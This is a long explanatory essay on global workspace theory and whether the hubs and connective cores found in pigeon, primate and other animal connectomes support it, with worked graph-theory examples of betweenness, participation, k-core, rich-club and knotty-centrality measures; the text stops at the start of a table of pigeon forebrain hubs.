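# Hubs and connective cores in animal connectomes as evidence for a global workspace

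## What a global workspace is and what a connectome records

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988, tries to explain how a brain full of specialised systems comes to deal with one thing at a time. Baars proposed that these systems have access to a small common exchange, the global workspace. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all of them, and in his account this wide availability makes it conscious. A connectome is a map of the physical connections in a nervous system, either between brain regions or between single neurons. Researchers can use connectomes to look for the kind of wiring a workspace would need. In animals as distantly related as pigeons, monkeys and flies, they have found small sets of regions or cells with far more connections than the rest. Whether those sets are evidence for a workspace depends on what the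 theory requires and what a connectome records.

### The working parts of a workspace

Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, trace the idea of a global workspace to artificial intelligence. Research groups around Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had many specialist programs solve a problem together through a short-lived memory that all of them could access. Baars thought this explained how the human nervous system, which is vast, parallel and mostly unconscious, produces a narrow stream of consciousness that takes one item at a time.

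The theory starts from specialised processes that run at the same time. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues listed five main kinds, for perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and movement. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) contrast the workspace design with a pairwise one, in which each process passes its results directly to the others without a common exchange.

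Because the exchange is small, the processes compete for it. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, put its capacity at one to four unrelated items at any moment. Two experiments illustrate this limit. In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different picture, and the viewer sees first one and then the other, but not both at once. In the attentional blink, two stimuli appear in quick succession, and the viewer misses the second after attending to the first, but not after ignoring it. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reconstruct Baars's view, a signal gains strength when several processes support it and when attention favours it, but to stay in the workspace it also needs positive feedback from the processes that receive it.

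Dehaene and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux later turned the psychological theory into one about neurons, the global neuronal workspace hypothesis. In their account, a signal wins when it passes a threshold and triggers ignition, a sudden rise in activity across distant regions that then sustains itself. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, add that ignition is exclusive: the workspace neurons that code for the winning content become active together, and inhibition silences the other workspace neurons.

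That one content is then broadcast, meaning that it spreads to many specialised processes at once. Baars and colleagues compare this to a fire alarm, which goes to everyone because nobody can know beforehand which responders a fire will require. Each hearer then interprets the alarm according to local conditions. They estimate that a single broadcast lasts about 100 to 200 milliseconds and that two simultaneous broadcasts would interfere with each other.

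The broadcast then changes what the processes do next, and their new results enter the next round of competition. Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure*, argue that much of the value of a workspace lies in this repetition. Their example is a robot that searches a room by the shortest route and keeps bumping into people. A fixed sequence of programs would keep planning shortest routes. In a workspace design, information about the collisions wins the competition and reaches every process, so the process that detects people can contribute to the next plan. By changing which output wins, the system can run its processes in any order. This is a design argument without experimental support, but it explains why a single burst of widespread activity would not amount to a workspace, since the effects of the broadcast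 have to feed back into the competition.

### Access and experience

Everything so far concerns which processes have access to which information. Philosophers call this access consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense when a creature can use it in reasoning, speech and action. Phenomenal consciousness is the having of experiences, such as the way red looks or a pain feels. The claim that access consciousness amounts to phenomenal consciousness is a separate one.

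Workspace theorists differ in how firmly they equate global availability with subjective experience. Mashour and colleagues use "consciousness" in their review to mean only conscious access, but they cite an earlier suggestion by Dehaene and Lionel Naccache that global availability is what people subjectively experience as a conscious state. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read the theory as committed to explaining both access and experience, so that information gets its felt character from being in the workspace.

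Wiring can provide evidence only about access. If an anatomist found a perfect workspace in a pigeon, we would learn how the pigeon's brain shares information. To conclude that the pigeon has experiences, we would also need to assume that sharing information in this way is enough for experience, and we cannot test that assumption with a map of connections.

### A small network

Connectome researchers use the vocabulary of graph theory, the mathematics of networks. A network consists of nodes, here brain regions or neurons, and edges, the connections between them. For example, in a network of seven regions, A, B and C might all connect to one another, and D, E and F might do the same. The seventh region, H, connects to A, B, D and E.

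The degree of a node is the number of its connections, so H has degree 4, C and F have degree 2, and the others have degree 3. The path length between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest route between them, which is four for C and F (through A, H and D). The groups A-B-C and D-E-F are modules, sets of nodes with denser connections among themselves than to the rest of the network. (Writers on workspace theory often call the specialised processes "modules" too, but a module in a wiring diagram may or may not correspond to such a process.) A hub is a node that has unusually many connections or lies on unusually many short paths. H is a hub in both senses, because it has the most connections and every route between the two modules runs through it. Kim and Min (2020), in *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure*, call a hub of this kind a connector hub, as opposed to a provincial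 hub, which links nodes within a single module.

To test whether H's position is remarkable or whether any network with these degrees would have something like it, researchers build null models, which are randomised networks that keep chosen features of the real one. For example, replacing the edges A–B and D–E with A–D and B–E leaves every region with the same number of connections, but C can now reach F in three steps without passing through H. Researchers repeat this process many times and check how often the pattern in the real brain arises by chance. This check matters most for claims about hubs that connect to each other because, as Kim and Min note, high-degree nodes tend to be neighbours even in a random network.

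Edges can also have a direction. A node's in-degree is then the number of its inputs, and its out-degree is the number of its outputs. If all four of H's edges pointed towards it, H would still have degree 4, but it would receive input from both modules and send no output to either.

### Three ways of making a connectome

The three main methods differ in almost everything that a workspace theorist would want to know.

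| | Tracer injections | Diffusion MRI | Electron microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | a brain region | a patch of grey matter | a single neuron |
| Edge | a pathway of nerve fibres from one region to another | a fibre bundle that software has inferred between two patches | the synapses from one neuron onto another |
| Direction | yes | no | yes |
| Strength | in some datasets, as a rough grade or a measured amount | a proxy, such as the density of inferred fibres | the number of synapses |
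| Excitatory or inhibitory | not from the tracer itself | no | by inference from the neuron's chemical transmitter |
| Main blind spots | pathways that nobody has looked for; circuits inside a region | crossing bundles; anything smaller than a few millimetres | signals that travel outside synapses; differences between individuals |

A tracer is a substance that neurons take up and carry along their axons, the long fibres through which they send signals. Anterograde tracers travel from the cell bodies to the far ends of the axons and retrograde tracers travel the other way, so anatomists can tell a connection's direction. Each injection reveals the connections of one site, so mapping a whole brain takes a great many injections, and researchers have often assembled maps from other people's papers. Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues (2013), in *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*,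 drew on more than four decades of pigeon studies. They defined 52 regions, without separating left from right, and built a matrix with a 1 for each of the 344 directed connections that had experimental proof. A 0 means that nobody had reported the connection, which is weaker than a finding that it does not exist, although each region had been the target of at least one tracer study. The matrix also omits differences between connections. For example, the inhibitory pathway from the striatum to the globus pallidus counts the same as an excitatory one.

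Such zeros can mislead. Kaiser (2023), in *Connectomes*, reports that Nikola Markov and colleagues injected retrograde tracer into 29 of the 91 areas of the macaque cortex in one systematic study and found pathways absent from CoCoMac, a database collated from older literature. Kaiser also cites an estimate from mouse tracer data that 73 per cent of all possible connections within one hemisphere of the cortex exist, the weakest about a million times weaker than the strongest. The pigeon matrix records only 13 per cent of its possible connections. The two maps cover different parts of different brains, but some of the gap probably comes from what each method can detect and what its users count as a connection. This matters especially for hubs. If most regions connect to most others, a yes-or-no map cannot distinguish the important regions, and identifying them requires connection strengths.

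Diffusion MRI works in living people. The scanner measures the directions in which water moves most easily, which in white matter means along the axons, and software joins these directions into probable fibre tracts. Each measurement covers a cube of tissue one or two millimetres across, roughly a thousand times the width of an axon. Where bundles cross or run close together, the software may miss a real connection or draw a false one. Kaiser warns that the resulting network also depends on how researchers divide up the brain and on their imaging and reconstruction settings. The first human map of this kind, by Patric Hagmann and colleagues in 2008, divided the cortices of five people into 998 small regions. Diffusion looks the same whichever way nerve signals travel, so the map doesn't show the direction of any connection and can't distinguish a region that only receives information from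 one that only sends it.

To map a nervous system with electron microscopy, researchers cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The images show the synapses themselves, including which cell is on the sending side. This takes so much work that for a long time the only complete maps were of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. A map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly followed in 2024. Even these detailed maps miss some communication, because chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can act on cells at a distance from the neuron that released them. Kim and Min describe a separate map of this signalling in the worm, whose hubs are different neurons from those in the synaptic map.

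None of the three methods records activity. Researchers often draw networks from activity recordings too, such as functional MRI, but an edge in those networks represents functional connectivity, a statistical dependence between the activity of two regions. Activity in two regions may rise and fall together because a third region drives both, even if they have no direct connection.

### From hubs to a workspace

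If a brain has a densely linked set of hubs, which the computer scientist Murray Shanahan calls a connective core, how much evidence is that for a global workspace?

Baars, who founded the theory, is cautious about inferring a workspace from anatomical hubs. In 2013 he and his colleagues argued that the contents of consciousness are too varied for any single anatomical hub to account for the workspace. They described it as a functional hub, a role that different coalitions of regions take up from one moment to the next. In 2021 Baars and colleagues called anatomy necessary but not sufficient for workspace dynamics. Mashour and colleagues also reject the idea of a single seat of conscious access, but their account relies more on wiring. They hypothesize that a distributed population of neurons with long axons routes information, and they cite Markov's tracer work on the macaque as evidence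 of a dense core among the areas where those neurons are common.

*A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) describes several ways a well-connected set of nodes could fail to act as a workspace. A dense hub may connect to many regions but pass on only one signal repeatedly. Some nodes receive widely but have little influence, and others do the reverse. A set could also contain good receivers and good senders but no internal route from the receivers to the senders. To separate these cases, Kanai built an artificial network of 64 nodes, with 48 in four specialist modules. The other 16 were four mediators, four senders, four receivers and four members of a dense but redundant hub. His measures, which track how activity enters a candidate set, changes there and leaves, distinguished the mediators from the other three groups. Because he built the network to contain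 these cases, the test shows that the distinction is real and measurable, but not whether any brain contains such mediators. The measures also require data on how each node influences the others over time, which a connectome alone does not supply, and Kanai warns against equating that influence with anatomical connection.

A connectome can therefore test some parts of the theory better than others. It can reveal modules and, if it records the direction of connections, show whether paths lead from many modules into a core and out again. A core with no outgoing paths could not broadcast, so a connectome can provide strong evidence against a proposed workspace. Evidence for a workspace is harder to get, because the theory also requires that the core have a small capacity, that contents compete for it and that the winner ignite. These properties depend on inhibition, connection strength and timing,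 and most connectomes record little or nothing about them.

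## How workspace theory came to predict a pattern of wiring

Baars's original theory did not imply any particular pattern of connections. In 1998 Dehaene and his colleagues proposed that long-range links between distant areas of the human cortex make up the workspace. Shanahan then restated the idea as a claim about the shape of a network, which anatomists could look for in any species. In *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, he recalls that he found Dehaene's case compelling but largely confined to the human brain. He wanted a theory that would also cover birds, which solve difficult problems with brains that are laid out very differently.

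### Why new combinations need shared routes

Shanahan's argument in *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (2012) starts from behaviour. In an experiment that Weir and colleagues published in 2002, a New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to get a bucket out of a tube. Shanahan is struck that Betty apparently combined two previously separate kinds of experience, bending pliable materials and fetching food with tools. He offers the case as an illustration and does not claim to explain the experiment.

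In *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, Shanahan (2010) uses the term "coalition" for a set of brain processes that continuously act on one another and together control behaviour for a while. When a dog follows the scent of a dead rat, for example, the processes that sniff, recognise the smell, turn the head and move the legs work together. If the dog then hears a familiar dog bark, this coalition breaks up and another takes over. An animal could do all this with a fixed set of coalitions, some innate and some learned by reward, but Betty the crow needed a new one to make her hook.

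For new coalitions to form freely, almost any process must be able to influence almost any other, including processes it has never formed a coalition with. Shanahan argues that connecting every pair directly would take a prohibitive amount of wiring. For example, linking every pair among 1,000 groups of neurons takes 499,500 two-way connections, whereas linking each group to one shared hub takes 1,000. Shanahan therefore proposes a connective core, a few interlinked hubs through which any process can influence any other.

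Besides a core, Shanahan expects the brain to have modules within modules and to be a small world. A small-world network has few connections overall, yet its average path is about as short as in a random network of the same size, and its clustering is much higher. The clustering coefficient of a node is the fraction of the possible links among its neighbours that exist. In the example network of seven regions, C has a coefficient of 1, because its two neighbours, A and B, are linked. H has a coefficient of one third, because two of the six possible links among its four neighbours exist.

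The first of two gaps in the step from new coalitions to a core concerns scale. The book defines a node as a process at a level above the single neuron and below the brain region, and the wiring argument is persuasive at that level. But most of the available maps use whole regions as nodes, and at that level brains can apparently sustain a great many direct links. In the mouse cortex, tracer data suggest that most pairs of areas within a hemisphere are directly linked and so hardly need an intermediary. A region that looks like a hub may also contain largely separate circuits, in which case signals that enter by one route can't necessarily leave by all the others.

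The other gap is that short paths do not require hubs. Shanahan describes how to make a small world by adding a few random links between otherwise separate modules, and the result has no connector hubs. One of his computer models, a set of coupled oscillators arranged as a modular small world without a core, also formed and dissolved temporary coalitions. He asks in the book how two processes that have never cooperated could become coupled except through a public channel. A possible answer is that they could use one of many indirect routes across the network. The case for a core therefore depends less on getting signals across the brain than on what happens when they all have to pass through the same few nodes.

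### Three jobs for the core

In the 2012 paper, Shanahan hypothesizes that an animal's ability to bring everything it knows to bear on a situation depends on a pronounced connective core in its telencephalon, the part of the vertebrate forebrain that includes the cerebral cortex. Under this connective core hypothesis, the core serves as a locus of broadcast, a medium of coupling and an arena for competition.

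Broadcast solves the problem of finding the relevant processes. Suppose a crow sees a piece of wire. Activity in its visual areas influences the core, and the core spreads that influence through the forebrain, where it activates processes for the various things one can do with a wire, such as pushing it, pecking at it or prodding with it. No central authority has to decide which processes are relevant, because each responds or fails to respond by itself, in parallel with the others. Of the three roles, broadcast is the one a wiring diagram can test most directly. If the diagram records direction, an anatomist can count how many regions the core reaches in one or two steps, and so how many a broadcast could reach. Whether the core ever influences all of those regions at once depends on the brain's activity, so Shanahan calls the core a "potential" locus of broadcast.

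Two processes are coupled through the core when each continuously affects the other, so each needs a route into the core and a route back out. A wiring diagram can show these routes. But if the core connects every process to every other, something must determine which ones are in contact at a given moment. The diagram can't show which ones they are, because the routes are the same for every pair.

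Shanahan's candidate for this switch is communication through coherence, a mechanism proposed by the neuroscientist Pascal Fries. Groups of neurons often fire in rhythm, alternating between moments when inhibition makes them hard to excite and moments when they respond easily. Spikes from one group arrive when another is responsive if the two are in step, but have little effect if they are out of step. Coalitions could then form and dissolve within a fraction of a second without any change in the wiring. Shanahan describes the application of this mechanism to the workspace as speculative. If he is right, a connectome shows which coalitions are possible but not which ones occur.

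Wiring provides the least evidence for the role of competition. An animal cannot go left and right at the same time, so one coalition has to prevail. Shanahan argues that the core, like any communication channel, has limited bandwidth, and that rival coalitions must compete for it. Callers on a telephone network share bandwidth fairly, by waiting their turn or accepting a worse line, but he proposes that in the core the winning coalition takes all the bandwidth and prevents its rivals from exchanging influence there. Because only one coalition holds the core at a time, a brain with many parallel processes produces a series of global states and can chain mental steps together.

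An anatomist can check whether many routes converge on a few nodes, but not how many exchanges those nodes can carry at once. A large brain region might carry several, much as a trunk cable carries many calls. Some traffic also doesn't have to enter the core. In one of the book's examples, a commuter crosses Victoria Station on autopilot while going over a quarrel with his wife. The quarrel occupies the core, and the processes that steer him past the newspaper kiosk run on direct connections outside it. The book also allows for minor connections that bypass the core, and for several pathways between most pairs of nodes. These make the brain more robust against damage, but the more of them there are, the less of a bottleneck the core can be.

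The book's two-part hypothesis makes the same division. The first part is that the brain contains a network with a pronounced core that can spread the influence of a coalition everywhere. The second is that only one coalition at a time can take over the core. A map of connections bears mainly on the first part. Shanahan calls the core a prerequisite for sophisticated cognition but "no guarantee" of it, and he allows that brains may first have evolved this layout to save space and energy.

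### From cables to influence

To draw conclusions about information from a map of fibres, Shanahan needs a further premise. He argues that one brain region can directly influence another only if a direct connection runs between them. He contrasts this with the Internet, where a file is split into packets that can take different routes and arrive in the wrong order, so we would learn very little from a map of the cables about which computers are exchanging information. He concludes that the brain's pattern of connections is "good evidence of how information and influence flow around the brain".

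On this premise, a map of connections can rule out some theories of information flow. If no fibres run from one region to another, the first cannot act directly on the second, and if no chain of fibres leads from the first to the second, it cannot act on the second at all. These conclusions need to allow for chemical signals outside synapses and for gaps in the data.

The premise does not support the reverse inference, from a connection to an influence. Shanahan accepts this in the book, writing that a fibre tract is evidence of a connection but no guarantee of influence. For the purposes of the theory, he defines a connection as a channel through which one process can affect another without a third process in between. The theory's network is therefore a network of influences, and the anatomical network is only evidence about it. Some thick tracts may have a negligible role in practice, and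 two regions may depend closely on each other's activity through intermediaries.

The contrast with the Internet is also weaker than it appears. Two computers can't exchange signals directly without a link between them either. The cable map is uninformative because the Internet routes indirect traffic flexibly, and Shanahan attributes the same flexible routing to the core, which he describes as infrastructure that can carry influence between any two processes. So his premise works better for the direct links outside the core, such as those that keep the commuter walking, than for the traffic inside it. A connectome can still identify the exchange points that flexible traffic would have to use, much as a cable map could for the Internet, but it can't show what passes through them.

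In his book, Shanahan formulated his two-part hypothesis after describing Hagmann's map of the human cortex, which has a set of connector hubs near the brain's midline. The human core therefore helped to shape the hypothesis and is poor independent evidence for it. Shanahan noted that nobody had yet made comparable maps of bird or octopus brains, and he listed what to look for in them: modules within modules, small-world properties and a pronounced core. The 2013 pigeon study, which did find a core, came after the hypothesis and was therefore a fairer test of it than the human data.

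### How strict is the anatomical requirement?

Workspace theorists agree that information must be able to reach many processes at once, but they disagree about how much anatomy this requires. A brain can therefore meet one version of the requirement but not another.

Mashour and colleagues give the most specific version, which centres on large pyramidal cells. These are excitatory neurons with long axons, found mainly in the second and third layers of the cortex, with some in the fifth. Early statements of the hypothesis placed the workspace in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, and the inferior parietal cortex, further back. In their 2020 review, Mashour and colleagues add that other hubs, including the anterior temporal and cingulate cortices and the precuneus, may be equally important. The prefrontal cortex still has a key role because it has a greater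 density of the neurons they think broadcasting needs.

Baars and colleagues claim much less. They neither assert nor deny that any one region dominates, and they treat the cortex and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with nearly all of the cortex, as a single system in which almost every link runs both ways. A conscious event could then emerge in different places on different occasions. They suggest the primary visual cortex for seeing a single star on a dark night, the parietal cortex for a coffee cup within reach, and the prefrontal cortex for the feeling of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. As a possible workspace, they mention a "functional" rich club that Gustavo Deco and colleagues have defined, a group of active nodes that is not rigidly tied to one part of the cortex. If the workspace does change location in this way, a fixed set of anatomical hubs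 can at most show where it could form.

Shanahan leaves out the cells and regions and first describes the workspace in terms of connectivity and dynamics. He then looks for a match in a particular brain. He works in this order because he wants a theory that could apply in principle to a human, a crow, an octopus or an intelligent robot. This makes the prediction testable in animals whose brains look nothing like ours, but also easier to satisfy. The book reports that even the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* is a small world and shows a degree of modularity.

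Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, keep the workspace design but place it in a different part of the brain. They compare it with unlimited associative learning, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka's theory, which ties minimal consciousness to the capacity for open-ended learning. They argue that the two designs correspond closely, but that both need important changes to fit basal vertebrates, the lineages that branched off early, such as some groups of fish. Drawing on comparative anatomy, they suggest that the workspace in these animals is the system for remembering events, which lies in the counterpart of the mammalian hippocampus. Mashour and colleagues place the mammalian workspace in the cortex instead.

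Whether the pigeon counts as having a workspace depends on which standard is used. A mammal's cortex is layered, whereas the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists of clusters of cells. If a workspace must contain pyramidal cells in the second and third layers of the cortex, the pigeon can't have one, whatever its wiring. It meets Shanahan's standard, because its connection matrix contains a core that includes the hippocampal formation and the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region that works much like the prefrontal cortex. The matrix doesn't record activity, so it can't show whether the pigeon meets the standard of Baars and colleagues.

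The global neuronal workspace was a hypothesis about the human brain, and its defenders may well reply that they never meant to require the listed cell types in every species. They would then have to say which features of human anatomy are essential to the theory and which are incidental. Otherwise, a negative result in a bird or a fish does not count against the theory, and a positive result supports only its abstract version.

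### An argument about insects

This question came up in a debate about insects. In *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, Klein and Barron (2016) argued that experience does not require a cortex, and that in vertebrates the evolutionarily old structures in and around the midbrain are enough. These structures combine information about where the animal is as it moves, what surrounds it, which of those things matter to it and what state its body is in, and use the result to select an action. Klein and Barron find the same functions in the insect brain and infer that insects may have experiences too.

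This is a problem for workspace theory, according to which much of what such structures do in people is unconscious. Shanahan (2016), in *Consciousness as integrated perception, motivation, cognition, and action*, gives the example of brushing his teeth. He has to find the brush and the toothpaste among other objects, register how they lie and carry out a complicated sequence of movements with both. His brain is evidently doing the kind of processing that Klein and Barron describe. Yet a moment later he may be unable to say where the brush was, and as far as he can tell its position played no part in his experience. The episode is unconscious according to workspace theory, even though it seems to meet Klein and Barron's criteria for consciousness.

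Shanahan considers the possibility that he had a primary consciousness of the toothbrush and lacked only awareness of that consciousness, as a bee picking out a flower always would. He rejects it because the position of the brush made no difference to what those minutes were like for him, and he thinks it unwise to overrule such a report from the outside.

His own solution is to make the standard relative to the animal. A behaviour qualifies if the brain integrates the resources it has, "whatever they happen to be". A human brain with a large cortex has language, working memory and much else to integrate. People can brush their teeth without involving most of these, so toothbrushing does not qualify. A small brain has fewer resources, and the same kind of behaviour may draw on all of them. Workspace theory, once "shorn of its cortical emphasis", could then apply to birds and perhaps to insects.

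The proposal removes the contradiction, but it implies that similar processing comes with experience in a bee but not in a person, only because the person has additional machinery that is inactive at the time. Shanahan accepts this and says that whether there is experience depends on the neurological context, though he does not explain why inactive machinery should have that effect. The proposal also makes the connective core hypothesis less specific. The 2012 version placed the core in the telencephalon, which insects do not have, so an insect's core has to be in some other structure. And in a very small nervous system, where most cells are only a few connections apart, complete integration may be so easy to achieve that we learn little from finding it.

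Klein and Barron care about an ongoing connection between perception, the sensing of the body's own state, memory and movement, and had already written that integration as such is not what matters. An anatomist who agreed with them would trace specific pathways and have little interest in whether the hubs were richly linked. Paul and Mendl (2016), in another commentary, questioned the step from similar functions to similar experience. People with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, can still reach for objects there and adjust their grip to the size. If humans can have such precise control without reported experience, finding the machinery for it in an insect does not show that the insect has experiences. Klein and Barron's reply to the commentators, *Insect consciousness*, traced part of the disagreement to different views of what subjective experience is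 and what the midbrain can do. No wiring diagram would resolve the disagreement about what subjective experience is.

### One theory for many species

Philosophers have continued to work on how a theory built on human data can apply to other animals. *Integrating mammalian and non-mammalian consciousness research*, an abstract for a 2026 conference of philosophers and psychologists, addresses a conflict in the evidence. Researchers who study mammals often treat the cortex as crucial to consciousness, while behavioural studies suggest that fish and many invertebrates are conscious without one. According to the abstract, a theory with two levels, in which older structures provide a minimal awareness and the cortex a richer kind, does not resolve the conflict, though it seems to satisfy both sides. It only moves the dispute to whether the minimal level involves real experience. If it does, the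 cortex is not necessary for consciousness, and if it does not, animals without a cortex are not conscious.

The abstract then distinguishes two strategies. One is to describe the essential design so generally that different structures can realise it in different animals, as Shanahan does with the connective core. This risks making the description so permissive that a tiny network satisfies it, which is known as the small network problem. The other strategy is to accept that consciousness depends on quite different mechanisms in different groups of animals, but then findings in mammals and findings in fish may no longer have any bearing on each other.

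As a remedy, the abstract proposes two linked kinds of model. A metamodel describes the functions that all conscious animals share, and an instantiation model describes the particular neurons and circuits that carry out those functions in one group. The example of a metamodel is unlimited associative learning, in which a central hub associates interacting systems for sensing, valuing, remembering and moving. The global neuronal workspace is the corresponding instantiation model for mammals, and Zacks and Jablonka's work on fish shows how studying a new group can lead researchers to revise the metamodel as well as apply it.

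This division of labour is sensible for the study of connectomes. It would make the connective core part of a metamodel, and an anatomist would need a separate account of what the core does in a pigeon or a fly before treating its presence as evidence of a workspace. Cases where the expected structure is missing are difficult because researchers can conclude that the animal has no workspace, that the workspace is somewhere else, or that the general model was wrong. According to the abstract, the choice depends on familiar criteria such as explanatory power and predictive success. Hindsight would influence that choice less if researchers stated, before mapping a brain, which regions should form its core and which result would count as a failure.

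## The pigeon forebrain matrix and how a core is measured

In their 2013 pigeon study, Shanahan and four specialists in bird neuroscience, Verner Bingman, Toru Shimizu, Martin Wild and Onur Güntürkün, found every feature that Shanahan had listed in his book. But they measured the core in several ways, and the measures select different regions. Even whether the core includes any part of the hippocampal formation depends on the measure.

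### Thirty-four tracer studies

The group assembled the matrix at a three-day meeting in Antwerp. They chose the pigeon because anatomists already knew a lot about its connections. Their 52 regions cover the main structures of the telencephalon: the pallium, which includes the counterpart of the mammalian cortex, and the striatum, pallidum and septum below it. They left out areas whose connections nobody had mapped systematically. They drew the 344 connections from 34 studies published between 1970 and 2012, which they list in a table.

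For all but three of the regions, researchers had used both anterograde and retrograde tracers, so they had more than one chance to find each pathway. Coverage is still uneven. The nidopallium caudolaterale, the region that resembles the prefrontal cortex, has 37 connections in the matrix. The table cites Kröner and Güntürkün's 1999 tracer study of this region for 35 of them, and that study is the only evidence for 10 of those. Regions studied less closely may have connections that are missing from the matrix, which would make them look less like hubs than they are. But anatomists may have devoted a study to this region because they already had reason to think it important.

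### Five measures on a six-node network

The measures are easiest to follow on a small network. Suppose nodes a, b and c all connect to one another, nodes d, e and f do the same, and one more edge joins c to d. Then c and d have degree 3, and the other four nodes have degree 2.

Betweenness centrality measures how many of the shortest paths in a network run through a node h:

BC(h) = Σ gᵢⱼ(h) / gᵢⱼ

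The sum covers all pairs of other nodes i and j, where gᵢⱼ is the number of shortest paths between i and j, and gᵢⱼ(h) is the number that pass through h. If a pair has two equally short paths and one passes through h, the pair adds one half. In the example, a and b can reach d, e and f only through c. That makes six pairs, so c has a betweenness of 6. By symmetry, d also has 6. The other four nodes have 0 because no shortest path between other nodes passes through them.

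This measure ignores modules. To find out whether a hub connects different modules, Shanahan and colleagues used the participation coefficient, which is higher the more evenly a node's connections are spread over the modules. They adapted it to directed networks by averaging over inputs and outputs:

P = 1 − ½ [ Σ (kᵢₙ(m) / kᵢₙ)² + Σ (kₒᵤₜ(m) / kₒᵤₜ)² ]

Here kᵢₙ is the node's in-degree, kᵢₙ(m) is the number of inputs from module m, and the output terms work the same way. The edges in the example have no direction, so each counts as both an input and an output. Node c has two connections within its module and one to another module, so its participation coefficient is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/9. Node a's connections all stay within its module, so its coefficient is 0.

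To find a network's k-core, one repeatedly removes every node with fewer than k connections until each remaining node has at least k connections to the others that remain. In the example, the 2-core is the whole network. There is no 3-core, because removing a, b, e and f leaves c and d with one connection each, so they are removed too. The innermost k-core therefore contains all six nodes and does not distinguish c and d from the rest. Nodes removed in the same round form a sub-shell, so the order of removal separates c and d, which make up the innermost sub-shell, from the other four.

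For the rich-club coefficient, one ranks the nodes by degree, takes the top N and counts the edges E among them:

φ = 2E / (N(N − 1))

This is the fraction of possible edges that exist, and it is 1 for c and d. The factor of 2 applies to undirected networks and cancels out in the next step. High-degree nodes tend to be neighbours even by chance, so researchers normalise the coefficient by dividing it by its average in random networks with the same degrees.

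Usually they have to estimate that average from a sample, but this example is small enough for an exact count. If the edge c–d is present, c and d each need two more partners among the other four nodes. Their choices overlap in one node in 24 networks and do not overlap in 18. If the edge is absent, each needs three partners, and 12 networks satisfy this. So c–d occurs in 42 of the 54 networks, the average coefficient is 0.78, and the normalised coefficient is 1/0.78, or 1.29. c and d therefore form a rich club by a common criterion that requires only a value above 1. Yet more than three quarters of the random networks also contain this edge, so its presence is unremarkable.

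The fifth measure was designed with brains in mind. Shanahan and Wildie (2012), in *Knotty-Centrality*, point out that a network can have an obvious centre without any node of unusually high degree. Their example has several equally dense modules, one of which lies in the middle. The outer modules connect to the middle one and never to each other, so all traffic between them has to cross it. Neither the rich-club coefficient nor k-core decomposition picks out the middle module, because its nodes have no more connections than the rest. Knotty-centrality instead combines the density of connections in a set of nodes S with the set's share of betweenness:

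KC(S) = E / (N(N − 1)) × Σ bc(i)

Here E is the number of directed connections among the N nodes of S, and bc(i) is the betweenness of node i divided by the total for the whole network. The set with the highest score is the knotty centre. In the six-node network, c and d each have half of the total betweenness and are connected in both directions, so the pair scores 1, the maximum. Adding a would lower the score to two thirds, because a has no connection to d and its betweenness is zero.

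Real networks can also have a rich club and a knotty centre in different places. In the power grid of the western United States, which has 4,941 nodes, Shanahan and Wildie found a rich club of 26 nodes and a knotty centre of four, with no overlap. The four nodes in the knotty centre have only four to seven connections each, but together carry almost 5 per cent of the network's betweenness. Practically any network has a set with the highest score, so Shanahan and Wildie defined an index that divides the score by its average in random networks with the same degrees. They consider a knotty centre pronounced only if the index is well above 1.

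### Paths and modules

Before looking for a core, Shanahan and colleagues tested whether the pigeon's forebrain is a small world. They used an index that compares the clustering coefficient γ and the average path length λ with their averages in random networks, γᵣ and λᵣ:

σ = (γ / γᵣ) / (λ / λᵣ)

The index exceeds 1 if the network's extra clustering outweighs any extra path length. In the pigeon, the clustering coefficient is 0.36 and the average path takes 2.4 steps. Against random networks with the same number of regions and connections, the index is 1.04, which the authors call insignificant. It rises to 1.40 when the random networks also preserve each region's numbers of inputs and outputs. The authors rely on this second figure, which lies between those for cat cortex (1.30) and macaque cortex (1.71).

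The lower figure, 1.04, is probably wrong. A random network's clustering coefficient is about equal to the fraction of possible connections that exist, which is 0.13 for the pigeon. But the random networks used to calculate the 1.04 have an average clustering coefficient of 0.26 and an average path of 1.76 steps, as expected of networks with twice as many connections as the pigeon matrix. At the correct density, the index would be well above 2. The small-world result is therefore probably stronger than the paper suggests, although a network can be a small world without having a core.

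To find modules, the researchers ran an algorithm that searches for the division with the highest modularity, which measures how far the connections inside modules exceed the number expected from the regions' degrees. The algorithm always produced the same two large modules. The researchers then adjusted the division by hand and arrived at five modules, which have a higher modularity (0.30 instead of 0.28) and make more anatomical sense. They justify the adjustment by arguing that a network usually has many divisions that score almost equally well.

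The largest of the five is an associative module, which contains the nidopallium caudolaterale, several regions that control movement and several sensory areas. A cortico-hippocampal module contains the hippocampal formation and the regions that supply it with olfactory and other information. The remaining three are a visual module, an auditory module and a viscero-limbic module, which includes much of the amygdala. The associative and cortico-hippocampal modules divide further, so the pigeon has the nested modules that Shanahan expected. The hand adjustment also matters for the core, because a region's participation coefficient depends on where the module boundaries lie.

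### Five hubs, or three, or four

Shanahan and colleagues ranked the regions by betweenness and by their numbers of inputs and outputs. They chose the five regions with the highest betweenness as hubs. These are also the only five regions in the top ten for both inputs and outputs. The table lists these hubs and one other region, the mesopallium dorsale, which belongs to the knotty centre.

| Region | Description | Connections | Betweenness | Participation | In rich club | In knotty centre |
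|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
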